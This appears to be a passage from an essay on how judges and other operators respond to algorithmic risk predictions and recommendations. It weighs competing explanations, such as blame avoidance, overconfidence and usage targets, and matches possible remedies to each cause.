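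Albright argues that recommendations reduce a judge's liability because the people who designed them share the blame if a recommended release goes wrong. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Judges may instead have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted, which would have made their assigned objective clearer. Or they may have treated it as a default that takes effort or courage to reject, as in the model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. To separate these explanations, a state could protect judges from blame without recommending anything.

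### Matching the remedy to the cause

Feedback and training suit operators who misjudge the machine's abilities or their own. Most of the evidence that feedback works comes from laboratory studies. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, such as a defendant's finances when setting money bail, but did not test this.

Judges can learn that a defendant they released has absconded, but never that one they detained would have returned to court. A judge who learns only from visible mistakes will therefore tend to become stricter. Courts could correct some of this bias by showing judges what happened to similar defendants whom more lenient colleagues released.

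Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that giving judges an algorithm's predictions has had at most modest effects on decisions about bail and sentencing. The judges may have had other goals, or good reason to doubt the predictions. A review of six tools used before trial found that, given one defendant who would go on to misbehave and one who would not, the tools scored the first higher 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

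If operators are avoiding blame, their employer needs to change what they are blamed for. Kentucky's recommendations seem to have done this, and they changed decisions considerably. But a recommendation protects a judge who follows it from blame whether or not it is right, so the state has to set the cutoff well. Increasing scrutiny is riskier. In the election study, it led judges to detain more high-risk defendants but did not reduce misconduct much.

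Letting people use an aid in private suits operators who worry about looking unskilled. It worked for Almog's freelancers, but reassuring the evaluator about their past record did not. Privacy would not help an operator who is simply overconfident, and it may be impossible in a court, where lawyers on both sides may need to see the risk score to challenge it.

When operators use a machine only to meet a usage target, the obvious remedy is to remove the target. Amazon and Meta employees lost their company-wide leaderboards in 2026, but no comparable group of colleagues kept one, so there was nobody to compare them with. A company could learn more by removing the target for randomly chosen teams. If those teams' AI use fell but their useful output did not, much of the earlier use served only to meet the target. If both fell, the target had encouraged worthwhile use.

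Choosing the wrong remedy can do more harm than making no change. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would happen if judges strictly followed the algorithm's sentencing recommendations. Fewer people would go to prison, but young defendants would get longer sentences. A reformer who mistook the judges' leniency toward young defendants for a prediction error would have removed that leniency without anyone deciding that young people deserved harsher punishment.

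Removing all discretion would also stop the judges who beat the algorithm from doing so. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* argues for keeping judges' power to override the algorithm when the data contain errors, a case is unusual, or the algorithm lacks morally relevant information. Rambachan estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced judges who made systematic mistakes, using a measure that combined missed court dates and detention. Automating only the decisions where the mistakes occurred never made the results worse, and improved them by up to 20% in the worst case consistent with the data. Automating all of those judges' decisions could make the results up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight detention received.

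Reformers can also do harm by mistaking an error for a preference, or a preference for an error. Suppose again that a judge detains defendants whose risk is above 20%. If the judge considers a needless detention and a bad release equally harmful but overestimates risk, deferring to the 20% line would keep a defendant with a 25% risk in jail, even though by the judge's own values the expected harm is 0.75 for detention and only 0.25 for release. But if the judge really does consider a bad release four times as harmful, a rule requiring release below 50% would force the judge to free a defendant with a 45% risk, with an expected harm of 1.8 instead of 0.55.

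A court that doesn't know whether a judge overestimates the risk or is strict on purpose could start by showing the judge accurate figures. A judge who had overestimated the risk and believes the figures would begin to release more people, while one who was strict on purpose would not. In the second case, the court would know that the disagreement is about how much harm each kind of mistake does, which more data about defendants cannot settle.
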